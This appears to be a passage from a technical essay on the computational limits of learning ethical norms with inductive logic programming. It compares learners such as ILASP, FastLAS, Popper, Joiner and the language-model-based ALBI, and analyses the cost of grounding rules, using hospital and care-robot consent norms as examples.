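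The tests also show that the number of hypotheses is not the main obstacle. The largest rule space among Law's benchmarks had 531 rules, which allow about 10¹⁶⁰ hypotheses, and every version tested solved that task in under a minute. The concern for a hospital is that 531 rules is a small space. Just 16 one-argument predicates produce about that many rules, with "not" allowed and at most two conditions in a rule. With 200 predicates and up to five conditions, the space is about 160 million times larger. At 100 bytes a rule, storing the list would take more than eight terabytes before learning began.

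The conflict-driven method did not address the list of candidate rules, which Law left to future work. Other systems share ILASP's limitation. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) describes several systems that list all rules in advance and concludes that they cannot learn rules with many literals. In *Turning 30*, Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020) make a related criticism of learners that give a solver one very large problem.

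### A norm that does not fit

A tighter language bias reduces the number of candidate rules by allowing fewer predicates, fewer variables and shorter bodies. With 200 predicates, lowering the limit on body length from five literals to three shrinks the space from 84 billion rules to under 11 million. But the excluded rules may include the right one. Cropper and Dumančić regard this trade-off as one of the main reasons why ILP is not more widely used.

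Consider a norm with two nested exceptions. Staff must not share a patient's health record with anybody outside the care team, unless the patient has agreed, and the agreement does not count if the patient was sedated when giving it. For an act A, this takes two rules:

```
forbidden(A) :- shares(A), health_record(A), to_outsider(A), not agreed(A).
forbidden(A) :- shares(A), health_record(A), to_outsider(A), agreed_sedated(A).
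```

Both rule bodies have four literals, and all of them are needed. Without the third, for example, the first rule would forbid a nurse to show the record to the patient's own doctor. Under a limit of three literals, no set of rules built from these predicates can express the norm. If the examples include cases that such rules get wrong, a learner that must fit every example will report that no solution exists. A learner that tolerates mislabelled cases is more dangerous, because it can treat the cases of sedated patients as errors and return a rule that is wrong about them.

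Helper predicates offer a way out:

```
confidential(A) :- health_record(A), to_outsider(A).
valid_consent(A) :- agreed(A), not agreed_sedated(A).
forbidden(A) :- shares(A), confidential(A), not valid_consent(A).
```

No rule body now has more than three literals, and the rules are easier to read. But a person must supply the two helper predicates, or the learner must invent them. Cropper and Morel point out that ILASP can invent predicates only if a person specifies their arguments beforehand. Invention can also be slow. One of Law's benchmarks involved learning the rules for how an agent may move through a grid, which required a single invented concept. The rule space had only 146 rules, yet ILASP3 took 18 minutes. The faster variant of ILASP4 took about 12 seconds.

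A less drastic approach is to rank the candidate rules instead of excluding some outright. *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation* (Schüller and Benz, 2017) describes Inspire, a competition entry that assigns each rule a cost and starts with the lowest-cost rules. An ordinary condition adds 1 to a rule's cost and a negated condition adds 2, while features such as many variables add more. If the rules within the current cost limit do not explain an example, Inspire raises the limit. For one task about permitted moves in a grid, only 29 rules had a cost of 5 or less.

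Ranking delays complicated norms without excluding them, but the trade-off remains. Inspire still needs hard limits to keep the space of candidate rules finite, and its default limit is four literals. The first consent rule, with a cost of 11, just fits, but one more exception would exclude it. Within the competition's limit of 30 seconds per task, Inspire predicted 46% of the test cases correctly. Schüller and Benz attribute many of the errors to learning from one example at a time, so the ranking is only partly responsible.

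A loose bias costs examples as well as computing time, though far fewer than the size of the space suggests. Cropper and Dumančić refer to a classic bound from 1987, by Blumer and colleagues. In its usual form, it covers a learner that picks any hypothesis consistent with its examples, from a space of size H that contains a correct one. To keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs at most

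(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

randomly drawn examples. For an error below 10% with 95% confidence, that is 51 cases for a single rule out of eight and 282 for a single rule out of 84 billion. The rule space is ten billion times larger, but the number of cases is less than six times as large. For a hypothesis of 50 rules, the bound rises to about 11,000. These are guarantees, and a learner may manage with fewer. Still, even 282 is far more than the four or six cases that the machine-ethics systems learned from.

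### How much the worst case matters

The counts so far include every possible rule, but a single labelled case eliminates most of them. A rule can condemn an act only if all its conditions hold for that act. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 200 predicates hold for an act a teacher has condemned. Without negation, only 638 of the 2.6 billion rule bodies of up to five literals fit that act. If no other factor mattered, the first premise would be close to irrelevant.

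Exceptions greatly increase the number of bodies that fit the case, because they need "not". The other 190 predicates do not hold in the case, so their negations do, and the case satisfies 200 literals instead of 10. About 2.6 billion of the 84 billion possible bodies now fit. The language bias can recover most of the saving by allowing "not" only for predicates that plausibly serve as exceptions, such as consent or an emergency. If none of 20 such predicates holds in the case, about 174,000 bodies fit. A computer can handle that many, but a person has to choose the 20 predicates, and leaving out a needed one makes some norm impossible to learn.

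The learner can also use one failed rule to eliminate many hypotheses. If the rule that exploiting emotions is unethical wrongly classifies an acceptable answer as unethical, so does every hypothesis that contains the rule, and the learner can discard half of the chatbot's 256 hypotheses in one step. Popper, the system Cropper and Morel built, relies on inferences of this kind. They are safe as long as learned rules do not cancel each other through "not". Once the learner also has to learn what counts as valid consent, an additional rule can override a wrong classification, so a hypothesis that contains a failed rule may still be correct.

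Background knowledge removes further candidates without any examples. If every nurse is an employee, a rule that requires someone to be both a nurse and an employee is equivalent to one that requires only a nurse. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space* presents a program that finds such redundant pairs of conditions before the search starts.

Real norms may also be short, or fall into groups that a learner can tackle separately. If the hospital's 200 predicates split into ten departments of 20, each department has about 760,000 rules of up to five literals. All ten together have 7.6 million, about 11,000 times fewer than the undivided vocabulary. But the split has to keep predicates that appear in the same norm together. An emergency in one department may justify breaking a confidentiality rule in another, and a learner given only one department's predicates cannot express that exception.

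Games provide some evidence on both points, since their rules determine which moves are legal and the people who built the learners did not design the games. *Inductive general game playing* (2019) turns existing games into learning problems and splits each into four parts: legal moves, changes of state, scores and the end of the game. Some of the rules are very short. In the counting game Fizz Buzz, a player may always say "fizz", "buzz", "fizzbuzz" or the current number. The rules for keeping track of correct answers are harder to learn, because the reference solution uses a helper predicate that the learner does not get. The benchmark deliberately omits the tailored language bias that had helped learners in an earlier competition, and according to *Making sense of sensory input*, ILASP got 40% of it right. ILASP therefore failed on most of the benchmark even though the problems were split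 up and some rules were short, but the score does not show how many failures were due to the size of the rule space.

The first premise is therefore a sound criticism of learners that list every rule, but it is much weaker as a claim about rule learning in general. ILASP generates its full list of rules before it processes any cases, so the cases can speed up the choice among the rules but cannot shorten the list. A learner that used the cases first could avoid generating most of the 84 billion rules.

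## Learners that avoid listing every rule

A hospital described with 200 predicates has about 84 billion candidate rules of up to five conditions, but its code of conduct needs a few hundred at most. Since 2020, researchers have built several learners that avoid listing all the candidates. FastLAS constructs its candidates from the labelled cases. Popper tries short hypotheses first and uses each failure to exclude others. ALBI gets its candidates from a language model.

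### Four steps from cases to rules

FastLAS comes from the group behind ILASP and removes the bottleneck that every version of ILASP shares. Law, Russo and colleagues (2020), in *FastLAS*, explain the algorithm on a task with two examples, whose predicates are the letters p, q, r and s. If the letters stand for permitted, forbidden, agreed and sedated, the task becomes a small norm about sharing a patient's record. In the first case the patient has agreed, so sharing is permitted and not forbidden. In the second case the facts mention no agreement, so sharing is forbidden and not permitted. Neither patient is sedated. A rule may conclude that sharing is permitted or that it is forbidden, and it may mention agreement and sedation, each with or without "not". There are 18 such rules, leaving aside those that contradict themselves.

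In the first step, FastLAS builds the most specific rule that yields each correct verdict. The body lists everything true of the case that the language bias can express:

```
permitted :- agreed, not sedated.
forbidden :- not agreed, not sedated.
```

It does the same for the wrong verdicts:

```
forbidden :- agreed, not sedated.
permitted :- not agreed, not sedated.
```

FastLAS uses this second pair only to identify rules that give wrong verdicts, never as candidates. A rule gives a wrong verdict on one of the cases exactly when it has the same head as one of the pair and no conditions beyond those in that rule's body.

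In the second step, FastLAS looks for shorter rules that each cover several cases. It finds none here because the two correct rules have different heads. If one case had produced "permitted if agreed and urgent" and another "permitted if agreed and in writing", FastLAS would have added their overlap, "permitted if agreed", as a third candidate.

The third step shortens each candidate as far as the boundary allows. The rule for permitted sharing has two conditions. Without "agreed", it would permit sharing in the second case too, which is wrong. Without "not sedated", it still gives the right verdict in both cases, so FastLAS drops that condition. The same reasoning shortens the other rule:

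```
permitted :- agreed.
forbidden :- not agreed.
```

In the last step, the solver Clingo finds the set of candidate rules that covers all the cases with the lowest total penalty. Here that set includes both candidates, and Clingo had to search through only two instead of 18.

Law and colleagues prove that this shortcut always keeps at least one of the best hypotheses. Each rule in a lowest-cost hypothesis must be a shortened version of at least one most specific rule from the first step, since otherwise it would yield no correct verdict and removing it would lower the cost. For each such rule, the second step keeps a candidate that covers the same verdicts and has all the rule's conditions, possibly with others. The third step picks the lowest-cost version of that candidate that stays within the boundary. The original rule is also a version within the boundary, so the one FastLAS picks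 costs no more. Replacing every rule with the one FastLAS picks gives a hypothesis that covers the same cases at the same cost and consists only of rules that FastLAS kept.

The proof assumes that a hypothesis's score is the sum of its rules' scores, and that no learned rule affects what another does. The third step needs an addition when some cases are mislabelled. A good rule may then have to get some cases wrong and incur a penalty, so FastLAS keeps several shortened versions of a candidate that get different cases wrong.

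With 200 one-argument predicates, a hospital case yields one most specific rule for each verdict, with 200 conditions. The bound in the previous section requires 282 cases for a single norm, which would give at most 282 such rules for that norm. In the second step, however, the number of candidate rules can grow exponentially with the number of cases, even if the vocabulary stays the same. A careful teacher might vary a typical case in one respect at a time, to show for instance that sharing stays forbidden at weekends or when the patient is a child. Every selection of these cases has its own overlap, so each new case can double the number of candidates, and 30 cases could give about a billion.

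### The speed tests of 2020

Law and colleagues saw no sign of such an explosion in their own two tests. In one, the learners had to find rules for splitting sentences into short phrases, or chunks, using tags that mark each word as a noun, verb and so on. In the other, they had to learn from annotated video when two people start and stop meeting.

| Task | Learner | F1 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
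| Chunking, 100 examples | Inspire | 0.733 | – |
| | ILASP3 | 0.757 | 210.4 s |
| | FastLAS | 0.751 | 0.909 s |
| Chunking, 500 examples | Inspire | 0.712 | – |
| | ILASP3 | 0.777 | 1,051.4 s |
| | FastLAS | 0.768 | 4.5 s |
| People meeting | OLED | 0.792 | 107 s |
| | ILASP3 | 0.837 | 523.3 s |
| | FastLAS | 0.907 | 263.8 s |

FastLAS was more than 200 times faster than ILASP3 at chunking, with nearly the same F1 score. With five times as many examples, it took about five times as long.

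For the video test, ILASP3's users had cut the rule space to 3,370 rules to make the task manageable. They limited the number of conditions, ruled out absurd combinations such as walking and running at once, and forbade a rule to use the same predicate twice. FastLAS worked without these limits on a space of more than 2⁴⁴ rules, or over 17 trillion. The rules it learned lay outside ILASP3's space and were clearly better, which is direct evidence that a tight language bias can exclude good rules. OLED, by the team that built ILED, was faster than both FastLAS and ILASP3, but it does not guarantee the best hypothesis and had the lowest F1.

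Seventeen trillion rules is about 200 times the hospital's 84 billion. A rule space of that size was therefore no obstacle in 2020, at least for a task that defines only when a meeting starts and ends.

### Permissions at Amazon

Law and colleagues also tested FastLAS on permissions to use a resource, which are a simple kind of norm. They used two datasets of access requests, one from Amazon and one about project management, and learned separate rules for each resource. In one version, FastLAS learned when to accept a request, with rejection as the default. The other version reversed this. F1 on held-out requests ranged from 0.86 to 0.97.

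Choosing the shortest rules is risky for permissions, because they tend to be the most permissive. In the example about patient records, FastLAS dropped the condition "not sedated" only because neither case involved a sedated patient. The resulting rule lets staff share the record of anybody who agreed under sedation. FastLAS therefore lets its user score rules by a criterion other than length. A criterion that favours specific rules would have kept the condition.

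On the project-management data, FastLAS accepted 90.5% of the requests it should have accepted when set to favor short hypotheses, as is usual, and 99.1% when set to favor as many useful rules as possible. But the share of its acceptances that were correct fell from 95.1% to 91.7%. Law and colleagues suggest that a security team should prefer fewer wrong acceptances, while a hospital where delays endanger patients may prefer fewer wrong refusals.

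Ordinary F1 can give a high score to a rule that would admit almost everybody. This happens because people seldom request access that they obviously should not have, so an access log contains few such requests. Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin proposed "universal F1" in 2018 to correct this. For each resource, it also treats everybody in the log who never requested access as having been refused, so each of them whom the rules would admit counts as an error.

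Suppose 100 people asked for a resource and rightly got it, and the learned rule would admit them but also wrongly admit 2,000 colleagues who never asked. If the rule makes no other mistakes, its ordinary F1 is 1, but its universal F1 is about 0.09.

FastLAS had a universal F1 of 0.01 to 0.04 on four Amazon resources with its three general-purpose scoring functions. Law and colleagues then wrote a scoring function for this task, which penalises a rule for each person it would admit and gives some credit for those who had actually been granted access. This raised the F1 to between 0.05 and 0.11. Two specialised methods scored about the same, at 0.04 to 0.12.

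The measure behind these very poor scores is harsh because it counts as errors some people who never asked for access but would have received it if they had. Ordinary F1 is too lenient for the opposite reason, and the log alone is not enough to determine which measure is closer to the truth. Moral training cases are incomplete in the same way, because a teacher labels only the acts that come to mind. A better search cannot fix this, since every hypothesis it compares fits the same incomplete set of cases.

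### Norms outside FastLAS's reach

The first version of FastLAS was fast partly because it solved a restricted problem. It did not allow recursion, which ordinarily means that a rule refers to its own conclusion. Delegation is an example, where a nurse may open a record if somebody who may open it has authorised the nurse. *NeuralFastLAS* (2023) defines the restriction more broadly, so that no predicate being learned could appear in the body of any rule, including the rules in the background knowledge. This excluded a duty to report forbidden acts if the program also had to learn which acts are forbidden. It also excluded the sales chatbot's default that an answer is ethical unless it is shown to be unethical, so somebody would have had to remove that rule before learning and put it back afterwards.

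FastLAS could learn only predicates that the labels were about. A teacher who labeled only which acts were forbidden could not teach the program what counts as valid consent. FastLAS could still learn the previous section's norm about sedated patients in its long form, without helper predicates, because the definition of its rule space sets no limit on the length of a rule's body. It could not learn the helper predicates that would make the norm easier to read.

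The last restriction required the background knowledge and the facts of a case to have exactly one answer set together. This excluded situations where someone has a choice and the norms have to determine which options are acceptable, such as when a nurse can either stay with a patient or fetch a colleague.

Later versions removed two of these restrictions. According to the project's web page (spike-imperial's *FastLAS*), the 2021 release can learn predicates that the labels do not mention and accepts background knowledge with several answer sets. It can therefore handle background rules that mention a learned predicate, as the chatbot's default does. A 2022 addition processes examples in windows, as ILED does, and adds candidates for each new window without redoing the earlier ones. Unlike ILED, which keeps every rule it has adopted, FastLAS is guaranteed to find the best hypothesis for all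 the windows together.

FastLAS still lacks recursion as of version 2.2.0, the version described in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026). The tutorial refers users to ILASP if they need recursion or want to learn preferences or rules that offer a choice. Delegation therefore still requires a learner that lists every rule, at least within this family of systems. D'Asaro also warns that FastLAS has no built-in preference for short rules. If the user forgets to specify a penalty, FastLAS treats all hypotheses that fit the cases as equally good and may return any of them.

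### Learning from failed hypotheses

Popper, which Cropper and Morel introduced in 2020, does allow recursion. It starts from hypotheses instead of cases and repeats three steps. In the generate step, Clingo produces a hypothesis that breaks none of the constraints collected so far. In the test step, the logic programming language Prolog checks the hypothesis against the examples. If it fails, the constrain step turns the failure into new constraints. Popper gives Clingo a short description of what a hypothesis may look like, and each answer set of that description is one hypothesis, so Popper never stores a list of rules.

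Cropper and Morel illustrate Popper with the task of learning a program that finds the last letter of a word. The positive examples are that "laura" ends in a and "penelope" in e. The negative examples are that "emma" ends in m and "james" in e. Popper starts with eight hypotheses and first tests the rule that the answer is the first letter, which gets both positive examples wrong. Two other hypotheses are the same rule with extra conditions, and extra conditions can't make a rule cover more, so Popper excludes them without a test. Next it tests the second letter, which is right for "laura" and "penelope" but also gives m for "emma", matching a negative example. Two more hypotheses contain this rule alongside another one and would repeat the mistake, so Popper excludes them too. The third rule it tests reverses the word and takes its first letter, which is correct, so Popper has tested only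 three of the eight hypotheses.

If a hypothesis misses a positive example, Popper rules out all stricter versions of it, and if a hypothesis covers a negative example, Popper rules out all looser versions. Cropper and Morel prove that these constraints never exclude a shortest correct hypothesis. Popper tries hypotheses from shortest to longest, so the first correct one it finds is a shortest one.

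The most relevant experiment with Popper used 200 predicates, as many as the imaginary hospital. Each predicate said that a player had pressed a certain button, and the task was to learn which buttons a player must press to win. Popper learned a rule with ten conditions within the one-minute time limit, from a space of about 10¹⁶ rules. Without its constraints, it could learn only a rule with one condition. ILASP2i and ILASP3 had the same limit because they had to list the rules first.

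The comparison is somewhat unfair to ILASP. Its developer, Mark Law, suggested a formulation that would have suited it much better, but it needed negation ("not"), which some of the other systems don't support. The examples were also unusually helpful, because they included every near miss, where a player had pressed all but one of the required buttons. This left only one rule that could be correct. To learn a hospital's norms from examples like these, somebody would have to think of a near miss for each condition of each norm.

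Popper was one of the systems without "not", so it needed a ready-made predicate, such as the chatbot's `not_supportEvidence`, to express a norm with an exception. This works for exceptions that the background knowledge already defines, but not for those the program has to learn itself.

A learner that finds the shortest hypothesis may still predict new examples poorly. *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2025) used Popper to find the best hypothesis under each of seven cost functions on more than 1,000 tasks. Choosing the smallest hypothesis sometimes improved predictions on new examples and sometimes made them worse. The best results overall came from minimising either the number of training errors or the combined length of the rules and the errors. The combined measure performed poorly when there were few positive examples,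 as is usual in machine ethics.

### Long rules, pointless rules and duplicates

Combo, a 2023 successor to Popper, still struggled to learn rules with more than six literals. *Learning Big Logical Rules by Joining Small Rules* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) extends it into a system called Joiner. The paper's example comes from Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule about structures made of coloured pieces. Suppose the rule is that a structure must contain a blue, a red and a green piece. Joiner first finds three small rules, one for each colour. Each covers the positive examples but also some negative ones. Joiner then uses a solver to look for a set of small rules that no negative example satisfies all at once, and joins them into one large rule.

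This works only if the large rule splits into independent parts, which share no variables except those in the head. Many norms about a single act meet this condition. For example, "the act shares something, it concerns a health record, and the recipient is an outsider" splits into three conditions on the act. A ban on giving a patient a drug they are allergic to does not split, because the conditions about giving and allergy must refer to the same patient and the same drug.

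Joiner learned rules with more than 100 literals with almost perfect accuracy, where Combo struggled beyond ten. It also saves time on shorter rules, because it no longer has to generate any rule that it could assemble from parts. In one game, this cut the number of rules with up to six literals from 1,986,422 to 212,564. With ten minutes per task, average accuracy changed as follows:

| Domain | Combo | Joiner |
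|---|---|---|
| Game rules | 86% | 96% |
| Zendo | 86% | 94% |
| Drug design | 53% | 98% |
| Films, actors and directors | 100% | 100% |
| Patterns in strings | 50% | 100% |
| Visual puzzles | 57% | 89% |

On a Zendo task whose best rule cannot be split, Joiner ran out of time and reached 79% accuracy, while an older system, Aleph, reached 100%. Joiner also needs error-free examples, a serious drawback for learning from moral verdicts.

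Another way to save time is to remove useless rules before the search. Shrinker, the program from *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)*, removes rules with a condition that follows from the rest, such as the one about a nurse who is also an employee. It also removes rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a number to be both odd and even, and rules with a condition that is always true or with two conditions that must pick out the same thing. After ten seconds of this preprocessing, Popper was faster on 178 of 419 tasks, by 20 minutes on average, and slower on 18, by about a second. The time it took to learn when one board game ends fell from ten hours to 33 seconds. Most of the gain came from removing rules with a condition that follows from the others.

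Shrinker has two weaknesses for learning norms. First, its proofs do not cover rules with "not". A rule that never applies is useless on its own, but putting "not" before its conclusion gives a condition that always holds, and a good hypothesis might use that condition. Second, Shrinker treats whatever the background knowledge does not contain as false. If no patient in the records was sedated when agreeing, it will treat the two as impossible together and exclude every rule that mentions both. This does no harm while the records stay the same, because the learner has no such case to learn from. Shrinker's results can usefully be carried over to other tasks with the same background knowledge, but a hospital that kept the old constraints after its first sedated patient agreed to something could not learn the norm for that case.

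Learners also waste effort on duplicate rules. A rule about a nurse X and a patient Y means the same thing if the nurse is called Y and the patient X, but a learner may count the two versions as different rules. The number of versions grows quickly with the number of variables in the rule's body. Deciding whether two rules are duplicates is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025), in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*, therefore use a quick test that removes many duplicates and always keeps at least one version of each rule. The test puts the variables in alphabetical order and rejects a rule if one of its conditions skips a letter that no earlier condition has used.

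This test shortened Popper's total learning time on 128 of 449 tasks and lengthened it on 12. The effect was greatest for rules with many variables. In a task about classifying trains, the test cut the time Popper spent generating hypotheses from about two minutes to four seconds with seven variables. With nine variables, Popper finished generating them in 17 seconds with the test, but had not finished after an hour without it. These gains matter most for norms about several people, whose many variables made the counts in the previous section grow quickly. Norms about a single act would not benefit, because they have no variables to swap.

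### A language model in place of the search

In all these systems, the solver generates hypotheses without using the meanings of the predicates. A language model may treat consent as relevant to sharing a health record before it is given any cases. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) keeps Popper's loop but replaces the solver with a language model. The model receives the background knowledge, the examples and the list of allowed predicates, and proposes three hypotheses, which Prolog tests. If none is correct, the next prompt indicates whether the best attempt was too general or too specific and includes some of the examples it got wrong. When a rule covers some of the positive examples and no negative ones, ALBI keeps it and prompts the model for more rules to cover the remaining positive examples.

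Benterki and colleagues compared ALBI with Popper on 30 tasks from Popper's own collection of benchmarks. Both solved all 30.

| System | Average rounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | 81.8 s |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 333.6 s |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 397.7 s |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1,631.9 s |

On average, ALBI needed fewer attempts, but each one took much longer. The results varied by task. On a puzzle about reversing a row of coloured pixels, Popper took almost 20 minutes, while all three language models found a solution in one or two rounds. A language model may therefore help most where the search is hardest, but these 30 tasks are a poor test of this because Popper could already solve them.

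To check whether the models had recognised the tasks from the predicate names, the team replaced every name with a meaningless label such as p1. ALBI still solved all 30 tasks but needed 1.9 to 2.6 rounds on average. The names therefore helped but were not necessary. Renaming does not rule out that the models saw similar problems during training.

ALBI also needs less guidance than Popper. A Popper user normally sets limits on the number of variables, conditions and rules, which can exclude the right norm. ALBI uses only a list of allowed predicates. However, its test step doesn't enforce that list, because Prolog checks only whether the hypothesis gives the right answers. In one task, the model used an inequality test that nobody had declared. This was helpful there, but a hospital may deliberately leave a predicate off the list, such as a patient's religion. If the background knowledge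 contains that predicate for another reason, ALBI could return a rule that uses it.

This flexibility means losing the guarantee of an exhaustive search. When Popper runs out of hypotheses, no hypothesis within its limits fits the examples, so the user knows that a predicate is missing, a limit is too tight or a label is wrong. When ALBI stops after 20 rounds without an answer, the user learns only that the model did not find one. ALBI does not guarantee the shortest hypothesis either, though it prompts the model to simplify what it has found. In one task without negative examples, this step turned a correct rule into an incorrect one that still passed every check. Cases of acceptable conduct would expose such a mistake in a norm, but a teacher who collects only violations would not have any.

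### How much of the first premise is left

The rule space grows steeply with the vocabulary, as the sceptic says, but this no longer shows that a learner must fail. FastLAS handled a space of 17 trillion rules and Popper one of about 10¹⁶, both far larger than the hospital's 84 billion. The growth of the rule space therefore gives little reason to expect failure on norms that state conditions on an act in terms of known predicates, even if they include exceptions and exceptions to exceptions.

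It is still a problem for norms that depend on each other, because no single learner has all the abilities such norms require:

| Learner | Exceptions with "not" | Mislabelled cases | Recursion | Best hypothesis guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastLAS 2.2.0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Popper, as tested above | No | In later versions | Yes | Yes |
| Joiner | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| ALBI | Possible | No | Yes | No |

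Suppose a nurse may open a record if authorised by someone who may open it, unless that person was barred from giving authorisation. A program needs both recursion and "not" to learn who may open records and who is barred. FastLAS cannot learn the recursive part, and this form of Popper cannot learn the exception. ILASP can express both but has to list the rules in advance, so the premise applies to it in full. ALBI might find the answer but is not guaranteed to.

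The experiments also tested narrow tasks rather than a whole code of norms. Popper learned a single winning rule, FastLAS learned when a meeting starts and ends, and the Amazon rules covered one resource at a time. Learning 50 independent norms would be little more than 50 such tasks, which a computer could run one after another. The experiments don't show how the learning time grows when 50 norms share concepts that the program must also learn.

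The number of cases is a more immediate limit than computing time. D'Asaro describes FastLAS as a system for tens of thousands of examples, so it could handle the 11,000 or so that the previous section's bound gives for a hypothesis of 50 rules. But the machine-ethics systems surveyed earlier each learned from a handful of cases, and a faster search does not produce more cases.

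## The cost of replacing variables with objects

A learner that has narrowed its candidate rules to a manageable number still has to check them against cases, and the sceptic's second premise is about how much computation that takes. Learners based on answer set programming (ASP) check rules by grounding them, which means replacing the variables in a rule with every relevant object. (Symbol grounding, the task of connecting a predicate to what a sensor or text shows, is a separate problem.) Each variable can independently stand for any of n objects, so a rule with v variables has up to nᵛ instances.

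### One norm, 160 million instances

A robot in a care home might have a rule against passing an object from its owner to someone else without consent. Some residents cannot consent for themselves, so the rule also has to mention the person who decides for the owner. Most residents decide for themselves, so this person is usually the owner.

```
forbidden(O,Q,T) :- hands_over(O,Q,T), owns(P,O), decides_for(R,P),
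                    P != Q, not consents(R,O,Q,T).
```

In words, the robot may not hand object O to person Q at time T if P owns O, P and Q are different people, R decides for P, and nothing shows that R consents. Three variables stand for people, one for an object and one for a time. With 20 people, 200 objects and a day of 100 time steps, the number of instances is

20³ × 200 × 100 = 160 million.

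At 50 bytes each, the instances of a single norm would take up 8 GB of memory. If its five variables had no types, each could stand for any of the 320 people, objects and times, which would give 3.4 trillion instances.

For any one rule, the number of grounded rules grows polynomially with the number of objects, as it did for the rule space with a fixed limit on body length, but exponentially with the number of variables. One more resident in the home adds about 16% to the 160 million grounded rules, and twice as many residents multiply it by eight. If the norm had to mention a fourth person, such as a nurse who witnesses the consent, the number would rise 20-fold to 3.2 billion. Adding variables to a norm is therefore a bigger problem than adding objects, which is the sceptic's concern.

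### What a grounder leaves out

Grounders avoid writing out most of these instances when they can. *Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics* (Beiser, Woltran and Hecher, 2025) describes how gringo, the grounder inside the solver Clingo, and its rival I-DLV do this. Both start from the facts and keep a list of all statements that could be true. They create an instance of a rule only if every condition without "not" is on that list.

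Suppose the robot's log for one day contains 50 handovers, and the facts give one owner for each object and one decider for each resident. Each handover fixes O, Q and T, the object fixes its owner P, and the owner fixes the decider R, so the grounder creates at most 50 instances instead of 160 million. If the facts also include every consent, the grounder can work out all the verdicts itself, leaving nothing for the solver.

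Most of this saving disappears when the facts leave several possibilities open. If the robot is planning the day instead of reviewing it, the solver may choose any handover, so all 400,000 combinations of object, recipient and time must be listed. The recipient is the owner in 20,000 of them, which leaves 380,000 instances. If residents can also give their things away during the day, ownership depends on the time and on earlier choices, so any object may belong to anybody and the number rises to 7.6 million. If the facts also leave open who decides for whom, the number is 152 million, and the grounder has saved only the instances in which P and Q are the same person.

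### The cost inside a learner

A learner may have to repeat this multiplication for every candidate rule and every example. ILASP gives each candidate rule a switch and passes all the candidates to Clingo together. If each of 1,000 candidates had 380,000 instances, as the consent norm in planning does, the total would be 380 million. Law and colleagues explain that in ILASP1 and ILASP2 the ground program also grows in proportion to the number of examples, and that its size is one of the main factors in how long Clingo takes. With ten such examples, there would be 3.8 billion instances. FastLAS has less of this problem because it passes far fewer candidates to Clingo.

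The switches also reduce how much the grounder can work out in advance. If the learner has to find out what counts as valid consent, whether a particular consent is valid depends on which switches are on, so the grounder cannot determine it beforehand, even if the facts describe the case completely.

Replacing variables with objects takes more memory when the background knowledge contains the facts of all the examples. *Incremental and Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Mutually Distinct Examples* (Mitra and Baral, 2018) describes this problem for bAbI, a collection of short stories with questions about them. A task with 1,000 stories has about 10,000 facts in its background knowledge, and XHAIL, the predecessor of ILED, runs out of memory on an input of that size.

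Pooling the facts from all cases increases the number of rule instances because a rule can then combine people from unrelated cases. With 100 cases of five different people each, a rule with three person variables has 500³ = 125 million instances over the pooled population, but only 100 × 5³ = 12,500 if the learner grounds each case separately. In general, for a rule with v person variables, separating k cases of equal size divides the worst-case number of instances by kᵛ⁻¹. A grounder can avoid some of the extra instances by itself if the facts tie each person to a case.

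*Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2016) gives each example its own small set of facts, called a context. This prevents errors that come from pooling the facts. In one of the paper's illustrations, somebody stays at home in one example because it is raining there, and goes out in the other, where it is dry. If the facts were pooled, it would be raining in both examples, and no rule about rain could explain why the person went out in only one of them.

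One experiment compared the speed of ILASP2 and ILASP2i on a task in which an agent learns which moves it may make in a grid, given where it has been. Each example had its own history of movements. ILASP2 put all the histories into one program. ILASP2i, which works with a growing set of relevant examples, ran in two versions, one that merged all the histories beforehand and one that used only those of the relevant examples.

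| Task | ILASP2 | ILASP2i, histories merged | ILASP2i, histories separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn which moves are valid (200 examples) | 444.5 s | 56.7 s | 39.1 s |
| The same, with a concept to invent (50 examples) | over 6 hours | 212.3 s | 9.4 s |

In the harder task, keeping the histories separate made ILASP2i more than 20 times faster and cut its memory use to about a sixth. The gain in the easier task was modest. Contexts may therefore matter most when the learner also has to invent concepts, though two tasks are limited evidence.

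Mitra and Baral went further and solved the memory problem with a learner that processes one example at a time. It learned the rules for each of the 16 bAbI tasks that needed training in 2 to 17 minutes, and it answered every question correctly on 15 of them. On images of handwritten digits, however, almost every digit took 160 hours. Mitra and Baral explain that the program has to recheck earlier examples whenever it revises its rules, which takes a long time when there are thousands of images and thousands of rules.

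Separate contexts do not help with time steps inside a single case. Suppose a resident consents to lending out a radio, withdraws consent an hour later, and the robot hands the radio over in the afternoon. A norm that covers this has to compare the times of all three events, so it needs three time variables instead of one. The consent norm would then have 1.6 trillion instances, or about 260 billion if the grounder kept only those with the times in the right order. Making the time steps a tenth as long would multiply the number of instances by 1,000. The program also needs rules that carry facts forward, such as a rule that a person who owned the radio at step 40 still owns it at step 41 unless something happened to change that.

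Whoever prepares the cases can reduce the number of time steps to substitute for variables by numbering only the moments when something happens. The file-sharing case that Corapi and colleagues used had seven events, so seven or eight steps were enough. This works for records of past conduct, but it is less useful for norms about duration, such as a limit on how long a robot may leave a patient alone, because those depend on the actual times.

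### Ways to ground less

The cheapest remedy is to split a rule with many variables. In the consent norm, the owner P matters only for finding out who has to consent, and a helper predicate can do that separately:

```
needs_consent(R,O,Q) :- owns(P,O), decides_for(R,P), person(Q), P != Q.
forbidden(O,Q,T) :- hands_over(O,Q,T), needs_consent(R,O,Q),
                    not consents(R,O,Q,T).
```

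The first rule has at most 1.6 million instances and the second 8 million, compared with 160 million for the original. I-DLV makes such splits automatically. They don't work if every variable shares a condition with every other, as in a rule about three people who are all related to each other.

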